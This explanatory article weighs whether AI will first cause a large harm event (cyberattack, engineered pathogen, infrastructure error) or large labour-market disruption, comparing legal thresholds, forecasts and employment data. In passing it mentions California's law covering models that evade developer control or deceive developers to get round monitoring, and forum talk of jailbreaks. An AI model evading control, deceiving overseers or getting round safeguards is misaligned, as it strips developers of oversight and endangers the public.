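# Will AI cause large real-world harm before it disrupts the labour market?

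## What counts as large harm and as large labour-market disruption

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause large-scale harm, for example through a cyberattack, a power grid failure or a medical error repeated across hundreds of hospitals. It could also take over enough paid work to push many people out of their jobs. Researchers, officials and forecasters take both prospects seriously but disagree about which will come first. The question requires forecasting two dates, that of the first large harm that people recognise as caused by AI and that by which AI has disrupted employment on a large scale, though either event may never happen.

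The order matters because governments and firms prepare first for what they expect first. A finance ministry that expects job losses within three years will look at unemployment insurance, retraining and its reliance on taxing wages. If it expects a crippled port or hospital network instead, the same money and parliamentary time will go to security standards, backup systems and accident investigators. The earlier problem is not necessarily the more important one. A billion-dollar cyberattack could seem minor compared with a decade of joblessness that began a year later.

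A good part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "large" rather than the evidence. Someone who counts a single death as a large harm, but only a new Great Recession as a large disruption of work, has more or less decided already that the harm will come first.

### Incidents, hazards and disasters

Much of the vocabulary for harm comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates policy. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws to distinguish harm that has happened from harm that might happen.

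An **AI incident** is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. The harm may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of people's rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The threshold is low enough that a recruitment program that rejects women's applications meets it.

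A **serious AI incident** is one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or comparably serious damage under the other headings. For example, a patient might die because triage software rated them as low risk and the doctor, relying on that rating, missed a treatable condition. An **AI disaster** is a serious incident that disrupts the life of a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. An example would be a faulty AI controller that destroys a region's transformers and leaves it without power for weeks, until its neighbours send help.

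An **AI hazard** is an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident but has not. This includes near misses. If a self-driving car heads for a cyclist and the safety driver brakes in time, the event is a hazard, even if the cyclist is frightened.

A **test finding** is a dangerous ability or bad behaviour seen in a laboratory evaluation where nobody outside the test came to harm, such as a model breaking into a simulated company network. It may be a good reason to expect a hazard once people use the model, but no number of test findings amounts to an incident. Recognition by an institution is separate from both, since a court, regulator or accident investigator may need years to conclude that AI caused a loss, or may never reach that conclusion.

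### The harm thresholds in use

Several laws and surveys have put numbers on "serious" and "catastrophic", and the numbers lie very far apart.

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest threshold. A single death or serious harm to one person's health counts as a "serious incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how this applies to high-risk systems, a category that covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A condition that puts someone in hospital can count as serious harm to health. Damage to property must make it unusable for its purpose and should exceed 5% of its purchase price. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples include contaminated water, records that nobody can reconstruct, and a substation that would take years to replace. A blackout across half a continent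 that ended within a day would probably not qualify, though any death it caused would. The bar for deaths is low because the Commission wants an early-warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns while they are still small. The European Union has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

California legislated for something much bigger. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) concerns "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A "catastrophic risk", under this law, is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Size alone does not suffice. The model must also have done one of the following:

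- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A specialised dosing program that killed 60 patients through a miscalculation would therefore fall outside the definition. The threshold of 50 people is also arbitrary. An earlier draft of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed, required more than 100 people and had the same $1 billion threshold.

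California's law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", a category with a lower threshold. A single injury is enough if it results from loss of control over a frontier model, or from theft of or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training). No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The first critical safety incident to make the news may therefore involve no injuries.

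The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and the same list of conduct. Section 1423 excludes loss of equity value from property damage, so a fall in share prices after an AI scare does not count towards the $1 billion. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

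Forecasters also need thresholds because they can't score a forecast without resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments). One question was about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Another was about a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, which today means more than 800 million people.

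MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a civilisation-scale intangible loss such as the collapse of democratic norms.

Public forecasting sites have set their own thresholds for large harm. On the prediction market Manifold, the question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million in losses, so 100 deaths equal $1 billion. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the page for *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) lists a related question about an AI malfunction that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032.

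| Threshold | People | Money | One event? | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" (European Commission) | 1 death or serious injury | "serious" damage to property | One incident or malfunction | – |
| SB 53 (State of California) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | $20 million |
| RAISE Act (New York State Senate) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | $20 million |
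| Manifold question (*Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*) | 100 deaths | $1 billion | Yes | $10 million |
| Expert panel, harm event (Forecasting Research Institute) | 50 deaths | $100 billion | Yes | $2 billion |
| Forecasting platform (Metaculus) | 1,000 deaths | $200 billion | Yes | $200 million |
| Delphi survey, "catastrophic" (MIT) | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | No such condition | $100,000 |
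| Expert panel, global catastrophe (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of humanity | – | Within five years | – |

The last column divides the money figure by the number of people. The ratio runs from $100,000 to $2 billion, so in each definition one of the thresholds joined by "or" is easier to reach than the other. In the Forecasting Research Institute's question, the death threshold is by far the easier one. A single airliner crash would meet it, whereas $100 billion is the scale of Hurricane Katrina. In practice, the panel was forecasting a 50-death event. In the MIT survey, the money threshold is easier, because a disaster could reach $100 billion long before it had killed a million people. The two surveys therefore cover quite different events, although both use the figure of $100 billion.

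The White House put the cost of NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 without AI, at more than $10 billion. The damage from an AI-run attack of that size would be about ten times the $1 billion threshold used in California and New York, and about a tenth of $100 billion.

### One event or many small ones

Most of these thresholds apply to a **harm event**, a single, datable occurrence that causes more than a stated number of deaths or amount of damage. **Cumulative harm** comes from many small harms, such as frauds, wrong diagnoses or unfair refusals of credit, that are large only in total. The Manifold question explicitly excludes cumulative damage.

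Whether fraud counts as large harm depends on whether losses are added together or each event is judged separately. The Forecasting Research Institute, as background to its forecasts, cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025. That total covers crime with and without AI, and the AI share is uncertain. Even if AI had caused all these losses, they would include no harm event unless a single fraud or break-in was itself enormous. Five years of losses at the same rate would total about $105 billion, enough to meet the MIT survey's monetary threshold even without such an event.

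The OECD definitions allow for this kind of harm. Perset and Aranda explain that the definitions include the phrase "series of events" because smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. That wording suits a regulator, but it complicates the question of which comes first, harm or labour-market disruption, because a running total has no natural date. Somebody has to choose when the count starts, which losses to include and what share of each to attribute to AI. A forecaster can include cumulative harm only by making these choices in advance, for instance by setting a threshold for total AI-enabled fraud losses within one calendar year.

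Some definitions of AI harm also include labour-market disruption. One of the 24 risks in the MIT survey is rising inequality and declining job quality, which includes the automation of jobs. On that reading, mass unemployment is itself a catastrophic harm from AI, and it makes little sense to ask whether harm comes before job loss. The OECD's "harm to communities" could also be read to include job loss. Harm and labour-market disruption are separate only if harm means deaths, injuries, destruction, theft and disrupted services, and excludes wages that people lose because AI does their work. Under that definition, a cyberattack that wrecked a bank and set off a recession would count as harm coming first, and the unemployment as its consequence.

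### How to measure a disrupted labour market

Labour-market disruption is a change in employment, unemployment or participation that is attributable to AI and exceeds a stated threshold. No statute sets a threshold for disruption the way SB 53 does for harm, so the thresholds have to come from official statistics and history.

The labour force is everyone who is working or looking for work. The **unemployment rate** is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one, so it leaves out people who have stopped looking. The **labour force participation rate** is the share of all adults who are in the labour force, so it falls when unemployed people stop looking. With *E* for the employed, *U* for the unemployed and *N* for all adults, the unemployment rate is *U* / (*E* + *U*) and the participation rate is (*E* + *U*) / *N*.

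**Gross displacement** counts every job lost to AI. **Net job loss** is the fall in total employment after also counting the jobs that displaced workers find and the new ones that AI creates. Headlines about millions of jobs at risk nearly always refer to a gross figure.

A hypothetical town of 1,000 adults shows how far these measures can diverge. At first, 600 of the adults have jobs and 25 are looking for work. AI then eliminates 50 jobs.

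| What the 50 do next | Employed | Looking | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Net job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the change) | 600 | 25 | 4.0% | 62.5% | – |
| All look for new work | 550 | 75 | 12.0% | 62.5% | 50 |
| All give up looking | 550 | 25 | 4.3% | 57.5% | 50 |
| 40 find new jobs, 10 look | 590 | 35 | 5.6% | 62.5% | 10 |

Gross displacement is 50 people in every case, but the unemployment rate triples or barely changes depending on what those people do next. If many displaced office workers retired early, the unemployment figures would still look healthy, and a forecaster whose question covers only unemployment would miss the displacement.

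Gross displacement is also hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a normal month, so AI could eliminate several hundred thousand jobs in a year without visibly changing that figure. Layoff figures also miss firms that stop hiring juniors but dismiss no one. The people those firms would have hired appear in the statistics, if at all, as somewhat higher unemployment among the young.

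### Three candidate thresholds for labour

**A lasting fall in one occupation or age group.** Suppose the threshold is a 20% fall in employment, relative to comparable workers elsewhere, that lasts two years. The United States has about 2.8 million customer service representatives, so a fall of that size would affect 560,000 people. If none of them found other work, the national unemployment rate would rise by a third of a percentage point, given a labour force of about 170 million. That would be disastrous for the occupation but barely visible in the national figures. People can reasonably disagree about whether it counts as large, but it is the threshold AI could cross soonest.

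A national rise in unemployment on the scale of 2009 to 2013 would count as large labour-market disruption. The US rate was 5% in December 2007, reached 10% in October 2009 and did not drop below 7% until late 2013. A rise of five percentage points today would mean about 8.5 million more unemployed people. The duration matters as much as the peak. In spring 2020, unemployment rose much higher than in 2009 but fell back within months.

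**A fall of several points in participation** would involve a similar number of people to the previous threshold, since three points of the US rate are about 8 million adults. But it would mean that people had concluded there was no work to look for. Ageing also lowers participation, and it accounts for a good part of the fall in the US rate from 66% in 2007 to under 63% in 2015. A usable threshold would therefore adjust for age or include only people between 25 and 54.

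None of these has a clear date, as an explosion does. The committee of economists that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007, and establishing that AI caused a downturn would surely take longer. Anyone asking which came first therefore has to specify whether they are comparing the dates when things happened or the dates when somebody recognised them. Using dates of recognition favours a harm event that has a known day and is investigated quickly, because it would be recognised sooner than a change in the labour market that began at the same time.

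### How the thresholds decide the answer

The grid below pairs three levels of harm with the three labour thresholds. The sizes of the harm levels come from the EU, California and the MIT survey, but here each size applies to a single event, without the other legal conditions. Each cell gives the answer that the thresholds alone suggest, before considering any evidence about AI's pace or uses.

| | Lasting fall in one occupation or age group | Unemployment as in 2009–2013 | Participation down several points |
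|---|---|---|---|
| **1 death** | Harm first | Harm first, almost automatically | Harm first, almost automatically |
| **50 deaths or $1 billion** | Open | Leans to harm first | Leans to harm first |
| **1 million deaths or $100 billion** | Jobs first, almost automatically | Open | Open |

The threshold in the top row, one death, has arguably already been met. In March 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. People can dispute how much of the blame belongs to the software and how much to the inattentive safety driver. If this counts as a death from AI, and labour-market disruption means a repeat of 2009, then the harm came first by definition.

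The pair of definitions in the bottom left corner instead favours "jobs first". A few hundred thousand missing jobs in one line of work would count as disruption, while harm would have to reach a scale that hurricanes, earthquakes, wars and pandemics have reached but no cyberattack has. Under these definitions "jobs first" is very likely right, but because of where the thresholds are set, so the answer tells us nothing about AI.

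Any event that kills a million people has also killed 50, so a higher harm threshold can delay the date of the first harm but never bring it forward. Moving down a column can therefore only shift the answer towards jobs. Moving from the left column to the middle one can only shift it towards harm, because unemployment could hardly rise by five points without some occupation suffering a lasting fall. The middle and right columns have no such relation, because unemployment can rise sharply while participation stays the same, and the reverse, as the example of the town of 1,000 adults showed. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion spans two rows, but in practice it belongs in the middle one because the deaths are so much easier to reach.

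Harm events and job losses can be roughly compared in dollars. If the 560,000 customer service workers each lost $40,000 a year, the total would be about $22 billion a year. If 8.5 million people each lost $60,000 in a rerun of 2009, it would be about $510 billion. These sums are crude, since they ignore benefits, new jobs and the effects of unemployment other than lost wages. Even so, the smallest labour threshold is well above a $1 billion harm event, and a rerun of 2009 would be about 500 times as large as that event. The closer matches are $1 billion with a single occupation, and $100 billion with national unemployment. Which comes first is open in both pairs, and depends on how quickly dangerous abilities lead to damage and how quickly employers cut jobs.

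## Why a harm event might come first

A harm event takes only one successful attack or one serious failure, even if many others come to nothing. One capable hacker might do a billion dollars of damage. No single employer can disrupt the labour market, because that would take job cuts at a great many firms. A fall of 560,000 in customer service employment would meet the lowest of the three labour thresholds, and that is equivalent to 2,800 firms each cutting 200 posts. For unemployment to rise as it did after 2007, millions of displaced workers would also have to look for other jobs and not find them.

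The case for harm coming first rests on four premises:

- People will use capable AI an enormous number of times in ways that could go badly wrong, by accident or on purpose.
- One such use is enough to pass a harm threshold.
- Attackers can take up new AI tools sooner than employers can reorganise work around them.
- Lasting mass unemployment requires AI that can do almost everything, and a disaster does not.

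### A small risk, repeated

Suppose each attempt at some kind of attack has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the result of one attempt doesn't alter the odds of the next. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 39% after 50,000 attempts, 50% after about 69,000, and 90% after about 230,000. A program that made 137 attempts a day would make 50,000 in a year.

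The figure of 1 in 100,000 is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1 in 10 million, the same 50,000 attempts would give a 0.5% chance of at least one success. Nobody has measured the true figure for any kind of catastrophe. Still, even if 99.999% of attempts fail, the chance that at least one succeeds can be substantial when people can easily make many attempts.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, makes the common argument that attackers need to find only one weakness, while defenders must secure the whole system. This is a good reason to expect break-ins but a weaker one to expect disasters, because an intruder who gets into a network must still reach something whose loss would cause a billion dollars in damage or kill 50 people.

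### Attackers need nobody's permission

An employer who wants AI to take over a job has to buy the system, connect it to old software, get legal approval and retrain the remaining staff. Criminals can skip these steps, as the consultancy ISG pointed out in *AI transformation is going great for cybercriminals*. The American government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton concluded in a report that attackers had adopted AI faster than governments and companies had for defence, according to OODA Loop's *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up*. Both firms sell advice on such problems, which is a reason to discount their warnings somewhat.

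Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a more specific reason in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*: the attacker's problems are largely technical. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attack either works or doesn't, and automated tools do well with such a clear signal. Defenders have no equivalent signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

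Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the need for skilled labour, rather than a shortage of weak targets, has limited the number of cyberattacks. An attack makes commercial sense only if its expected return exceeds its cost. If a small firm would pay a $50,000 ransom and an attack has a 1% chance of success, the expected return is $500. The attack would lose money if it took $2,000 of a hacker's time, but it would be profitable if it took $20 of computing. Murphy and Stone think many firms with neglected security have survived because they weren't worth attacking. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

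Studies of what criminals do with AI give this premise less support. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that criminals had adopted AI unevenly, mostly in schemes that already relied on automation and earned little per victim, such as social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams. Coding assistants helped people who could already code, while beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts. From January 2026 forum members took up AI coding tools in large numbers, but mainly for ordinary programming, and many then complained that they couldn't make money from what they built.

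*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the forum Dread, divides fraud into six stages. Talk of AI clustered in the early stages, where fraudsters acquire skills and techniques. The two stages in which they carry out the fraud and extract the money contained only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000.

Forum discussion is an imperfect guide to how much people use AI. Hughes and colleagues noticed that discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, perhaps because the methods worked and people no longer needed to ask about them. Their study also left out organised crime groups and states, which are the most likely sources of a billion-dollar attack. The situation may also be changing, since the NCSC reported in late November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

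The premise looks right about obstacles, but it is too early to say the same about results. Most of these writers compare attackers with defenders, whereas the order of events depends on how attackers compare with employers. It is reasonable to treat employers like defenders, since they face much the same procurement and legacy software as security teams, but none of these writers has measured whether the comparison holds.

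### How capable AI must be to cause lasting unemployment

Holden Karnofsky, who writes on the long-run effects of AI, made the best-known argument that extreme danger could arrive before mass joblessness. In *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, he responds to the many people who treat unemployment as the near-term problem and threats to humanity as a distant one. He thinks they underestimate how versatile AI would have to be to put people permanently out of work, though he accepts that they could be right.

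If AI made truck drivers unnecessary, more than 3 million Americans would lose their jobs, but Karnofsky expects that they would find others, as displaced workers have done through centuries of automation. For them to stay unemployed, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task that anyone would pay for. Karnofsky lists work that people might still do, including caring for people who want human contact, intricate manual jobs, interviewing neighbours, producing training data for tasks that AI struggles with, and perhaps labour on small, picturesque farms. These jobs could pay well, because automation elsewhere would have made society richer.

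Low-skilled workers would therefore be truly unemployable only if AI and robots could do everything that, say, 10% of humans can do. That could require human-level language, logic, fine motor control and social skill. Karnofsky asks how far such AI is from AI that can do everything successful scientists and engineers do. He calls the latter PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", and believes it could bring an explosion of productivity or even human extinction. The gap may be short, and PASTA might even come first, since a system can do research without matching humans at some kinds of motor control and social interaction. Karnofsky thinks that anyone who expects AI to master low-skilled work decades before high-skilled work is assuming that the same things are difficult for AI as for people.

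The argument is persuasive about permanent unemployment. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts*, a post that Seyed M. Hosseini co-wrote, supports it with economic reasoning. According to the post, employment need not fall even if AI automated 99% of tasks, provided that demand for the remaining 1% grew enough. Wages might fall instead of employment. People might also keep jobs that AI could do better, because the computing power would earn more doing other work.

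But neither a recession-sized rise in unemployment nor a lasting decline in one occupation has to be permanent or universal. Karnofsky sets temporary displacement aside because he sees no case that it would differ importantly from the ordinary churn of jobs. Hosseini and his co-author take it more seriously. They think a lawyer or software engineer might search for work for a long time if AI had also automated similar occupations. The slump after 2007 lasted for years, and it didn't require machines to outperform workers. Automating truck driving alone would not raise unemployment as much as that slump did. If all 3 million US drivers became unemployed on the same day, the national rate would rise by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with five after 2007. Automating several such occupations together might cause a comparable rise, even with AI far less capable than Karnofsky describes.

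The argument also compares what AI systems could do, and a system able to threaten humanity might never do so. It compares the most extreme harm with the most extreme job loss, so it doesn't show whether a $1 billion cyberattack would come before a bad recession.

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini judged that large-scale phishing and similar attacks would require models not much better than those of March 2025, while mass unemployment would require models quite a bit better. Carlini judged that individuals would need still better models to commit catastrophes with AI, for example with a bioweapon. This ordering supports "harm first" for cumulative harm, but it places the worst harm events after mass unemployment.

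In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) doubts that either extreme would come first. If AI agents with their own aims can outcompete humans at every job, they can probably also outcompete them at investing, persuasion and politics. People would then lose their wages and their control over the future through the same process. This is a fair reply to Karnofsky's pairing, but it hardly applies to smaller harms, such as an event that kills 50 people.

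### When attempts are linked and defences change

The 39% in the worked example depends on two doubtful assumptions: that attempts are independent and that the chance of success stays fixed. The table keeps the 50,000 attempts and changes the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Fixed chance of 1 in 100,000, attempts independent | 39% |
| Chance starts at 1 in 100,000 and halves after every 10,000 attempts | 18% |
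| Chance starts at 1 in 100,000 and doubles after every 10,000 attempts | 95% |
| All attempts meet the same defence, which has a 1 in 10 chance of being weak (1 in 10,000 per attempt) and is otherwise perfect | 10% |

In the last row, the average chance per attempt is still 1 in 100,000, but the overall risk is only a quarter as high. All 50,000 attempts face the same defence, so they all fail if it is sound, while if it is weak, at least one catastrophe is nearly certain and there may be several. For a given average chance per attempt, relying on the same software therefore makes a disaster less likely, but it can also make the disaster larger, because the same flaw exists everywhere the software is used.

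The halving and doubling rows matter more for the order of events. If defenders learn from each wave of attacks, the total risk levels off at about 18%, however many attempts are made. If attackers' tools improve faster than defences, catastrophe soon becomes almost certain. The number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless we also know whether attackers or defenders are improving faster.

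### Defenders have AI too

Any fixed piece of software has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who invests enough could in principle find them all. Murphy and Stone take this point from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment on both sides favours attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. Something like this may be happening now. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November 2026 that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation at that time, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

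Test results don't clearly favour attackers either. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) covers contests in which AI agents tried to break into live opponents' systems while defending their own, and earned marks for keeping services running. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if the service stayed available, they found no statistically significant difference between the success rates of attack and defence. This doesn't prove that the two are equal, and the researchers call for tests with realistic obstacles to patching, which can take a very long time in a hospital.

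People who expect harm first reply that the average defender matters less than the worst one. Google can search its code with AI and patch it overnight, but a water company running twenty-year-old software can't. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to invest only after an attack has hurt them. Software also keeps changing, and each change can introduce new flaws. Somewhat more encouragingly, the NCSC found that this autumn's attacks were easy to detect, exploited no new kinds of weakness, and were nearly all preventable by standard good practice (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in the end.

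### Most harm is small

Small attacks vastly outnumber large ones. The frequency of very large attacks depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose 10,000 attacks a year each cost at least $100,000. If attacks ten times as costly are ten times as rare, one attack a year will cost at least $1 billion. If they are 30 times as rare, there will be one that large about every 80 years. AI that multiplied the number of attacks by ten would make billion-dollar attacks ten times as frequent in both cases, if the new attacks had the same mix of sizes as the old.

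That proviso is questionable. The growth that Hughes and colleagues found was in schemes that earn little per victim. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but doubts it will change their goals. A fraudster gains nothing from wrecking a power grid. Carlini, writing about faulty AI systems, wasn't particularly worried about one failure that costs billions, and found a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people much more plausible. A former head of the NCSC also told Computer Weekly that there had been a lot of hype in the past about ever more cyber catastrophe.

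However, a careless attacker using a tool that spreads by itself can cause a billion dollars of damage without intending to. NotPetya, for example, began as an attack on Ukraine and caused damage worldwide.

### Whether early damage would prevent worse

Smaller incidents might frighten governments and AI companies into imposing restrictions before anything large happens. There is some evidence that restrictions work. After 2024, forum users told one another that jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that lasted more than a week were hard to find, and Hughes and colleagues concluded that such difficulties had helped to stop some kinds of abuse from growing. But the attackers the NCSC described in November were using cheap open models, which anyone can run without a company's permission, or illegally resold access to closed ones.

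The warning incident also has to be large enough to prompt restrictions but too small to count as the harm event. One commenter on Grace's post imagined a "fire alarm" incident with dozens of deaths that leads to pauses and bans. If 50 or more people died, it would itself be the harm event, and a ban would then hold back job losses as well. So the objection counts against "harm first" only if people react to incidents well below that threshold and their response restricts attackers more than employers.

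### Cyberattacks, biology and infrastructure errors

The premises don't hold equally for the three kinds of harm that people most often have in mind.

| Premise | Cyberattacks | Engineered pathogens | Infrastructure errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many attempts or uses | Yes | No | Yes, after installation |
| No purchase or approval needed | Yes | No, it takes a laboratory and materials | No |
| One success passes 50 deaths or $1 billion | Rarely | Almost certainly, if an epidemic starts | Mainly if many sites share the fault |

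Cyberattacks best fit the argument that harm will come first. As Murphy and Stone observe, an attacker needs only a laptop. The main weakness in this argument is that a cyberattack may not do enough damage to count as large-scale harm. An attack on essential services is the most likely to do so. In November 2026 the NCSC warned, in *Cyber chief*, that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

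Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader its journalists ask in private names an engineered pathogen as the greatest worry, while calling the scenario unlikely. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from lone attackers based on how many people have the skill, how many of those could avoid being stopped, how many would try, and how often an attack would become an epidemic. The estimated annual risk is 0.15% without AI help, and about 1% if AI can coach an extra tenth of science graduates through making a virus as complex as influenza and can also help plan the attack.

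Righetti puts the chance that an attack takes off at about 20%. Dividing the annual chance of an epidemic by that figure gives roughly one capable attempt every 130 years without AI and one every 20 years with it. The danger comes from the size of each success, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths, rather than from the number of attempts. With AI, the chance of such an epidemic is 1% a year, or about 5% over five years. That is a terrible risk, but too low on its own to make large harm likely to come before labour-market disruption. These figures rest on judgement because no AI-enabled biological attack has yet happened, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

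Infrastructure errors, such as a faulty grid controller or a dosing program that miscalculates, fit the premise of many uses but not the premise about speed. A hospital or grid operator has to buy the system, test it and often get a regulator's approval, much as an employer does before replacing staff. If AI spreads slowly through firms, this kind of harm will also arrive slowly. Carlini worries that managers will install systems that can't do the job, because the systems are cheap or because the managers believe the hype. A bad dosing program might kill a few patients in one hospital before anyone noticed, but if 300 hospitals used it, it could kill more than 50 in a day.

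## Why job losses might come first, and why both might be slow

The case for harm coming first relies on criminals adopting AI faster than employers do. People who expect job losses first reply that there is far more money behind adoption by employers. AI companies sell their products largely as a way to get work done with less paid labour, and they earn more when customers use the products that way. Harmful uses have few such backers. Laws forbid them, developers train their models to refuse to help with them, and the intended victims defend themselves.

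In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Tawil (2026) writes that AI attracts employers because it runs day and night, involves no unions, and incurs no health insurance costs or payroll tax. The US government is also trying to speed up AI adoption, partly to stay ahead of China.

Someone has to check the software's work, but a firm can still save money after paying for that. Suppose an AI agent costs $500 a month and does the job of an analyst who earns $100,000 a year. If another analyst on the same salary spends a quarter of their time supervising it, the work costs $31,000 a year, less than a third of the original salary.

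The contrast between jobs and harm is clearest for accidents and mass killings, from which hardly anyone profits. It is much weaker for cybercrime, because attackers also want money and can use open models. Some laws also protect jobs, such as licensing rules that reserve certain tasks in medicine, law and finance for qualified people.

### Rivals and unfilled posts

A firm that would rather keep its staff may have to cut jobs once a competitor lowers its prices. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* gives an example from Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at Carnegie: firms in markets such as the Philippines have used AI to charge less, which puts pressure on American companies. The economist Raghuram Rajan doubts that such pressure works quickly. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, he points out that customers also pay for reliable service, which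 established firms have the processes to provide even with old technology.

Employers can also shed jobs without telling anyone. In the sequence Axios described in 2025, firms stop creating posts, then stop hiring replacements for people who leave, and only then replace existing staff with AI. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, human resources executives see AI's effects mainly when firms merge roles or avoid hiring. If a fifth of a firm's staff leave each year and the firm fills only half of the vacancies, it will have 27% fewer staff after three years without dismissing anyone.

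Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to declare on mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part. By late May 2026 only one company had said it did, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, according to *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026). This is evidence against a wave of AI layoffs, but the notices don't cover vacated posts that employers didn't refill.

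Some firms cut jobs before they have AI that can do the work. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had installed. They blame hype, and note that 59% of American hiring managers admit to playing up AI when they explain layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than money trouble. The survey still gives some support to "jobs first", because a mistaken belief in AI can lead firms to cut jobs, whereas a cyberattack has to work before it does any damage.

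### Amodei's warning and McCrory's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known warning about jobs in May 2025. He told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He gave no probability, and the five years end in May 2030. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so a rate of 10–20% would mean roughly 10 to 27 million more people out of work. Even a rise to 10% would be larger than the rise after 2007.

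Amodei's emphasis has changed several times since. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May, as Fortune (2026) reported, he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. He also cautioned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies. By June he was saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

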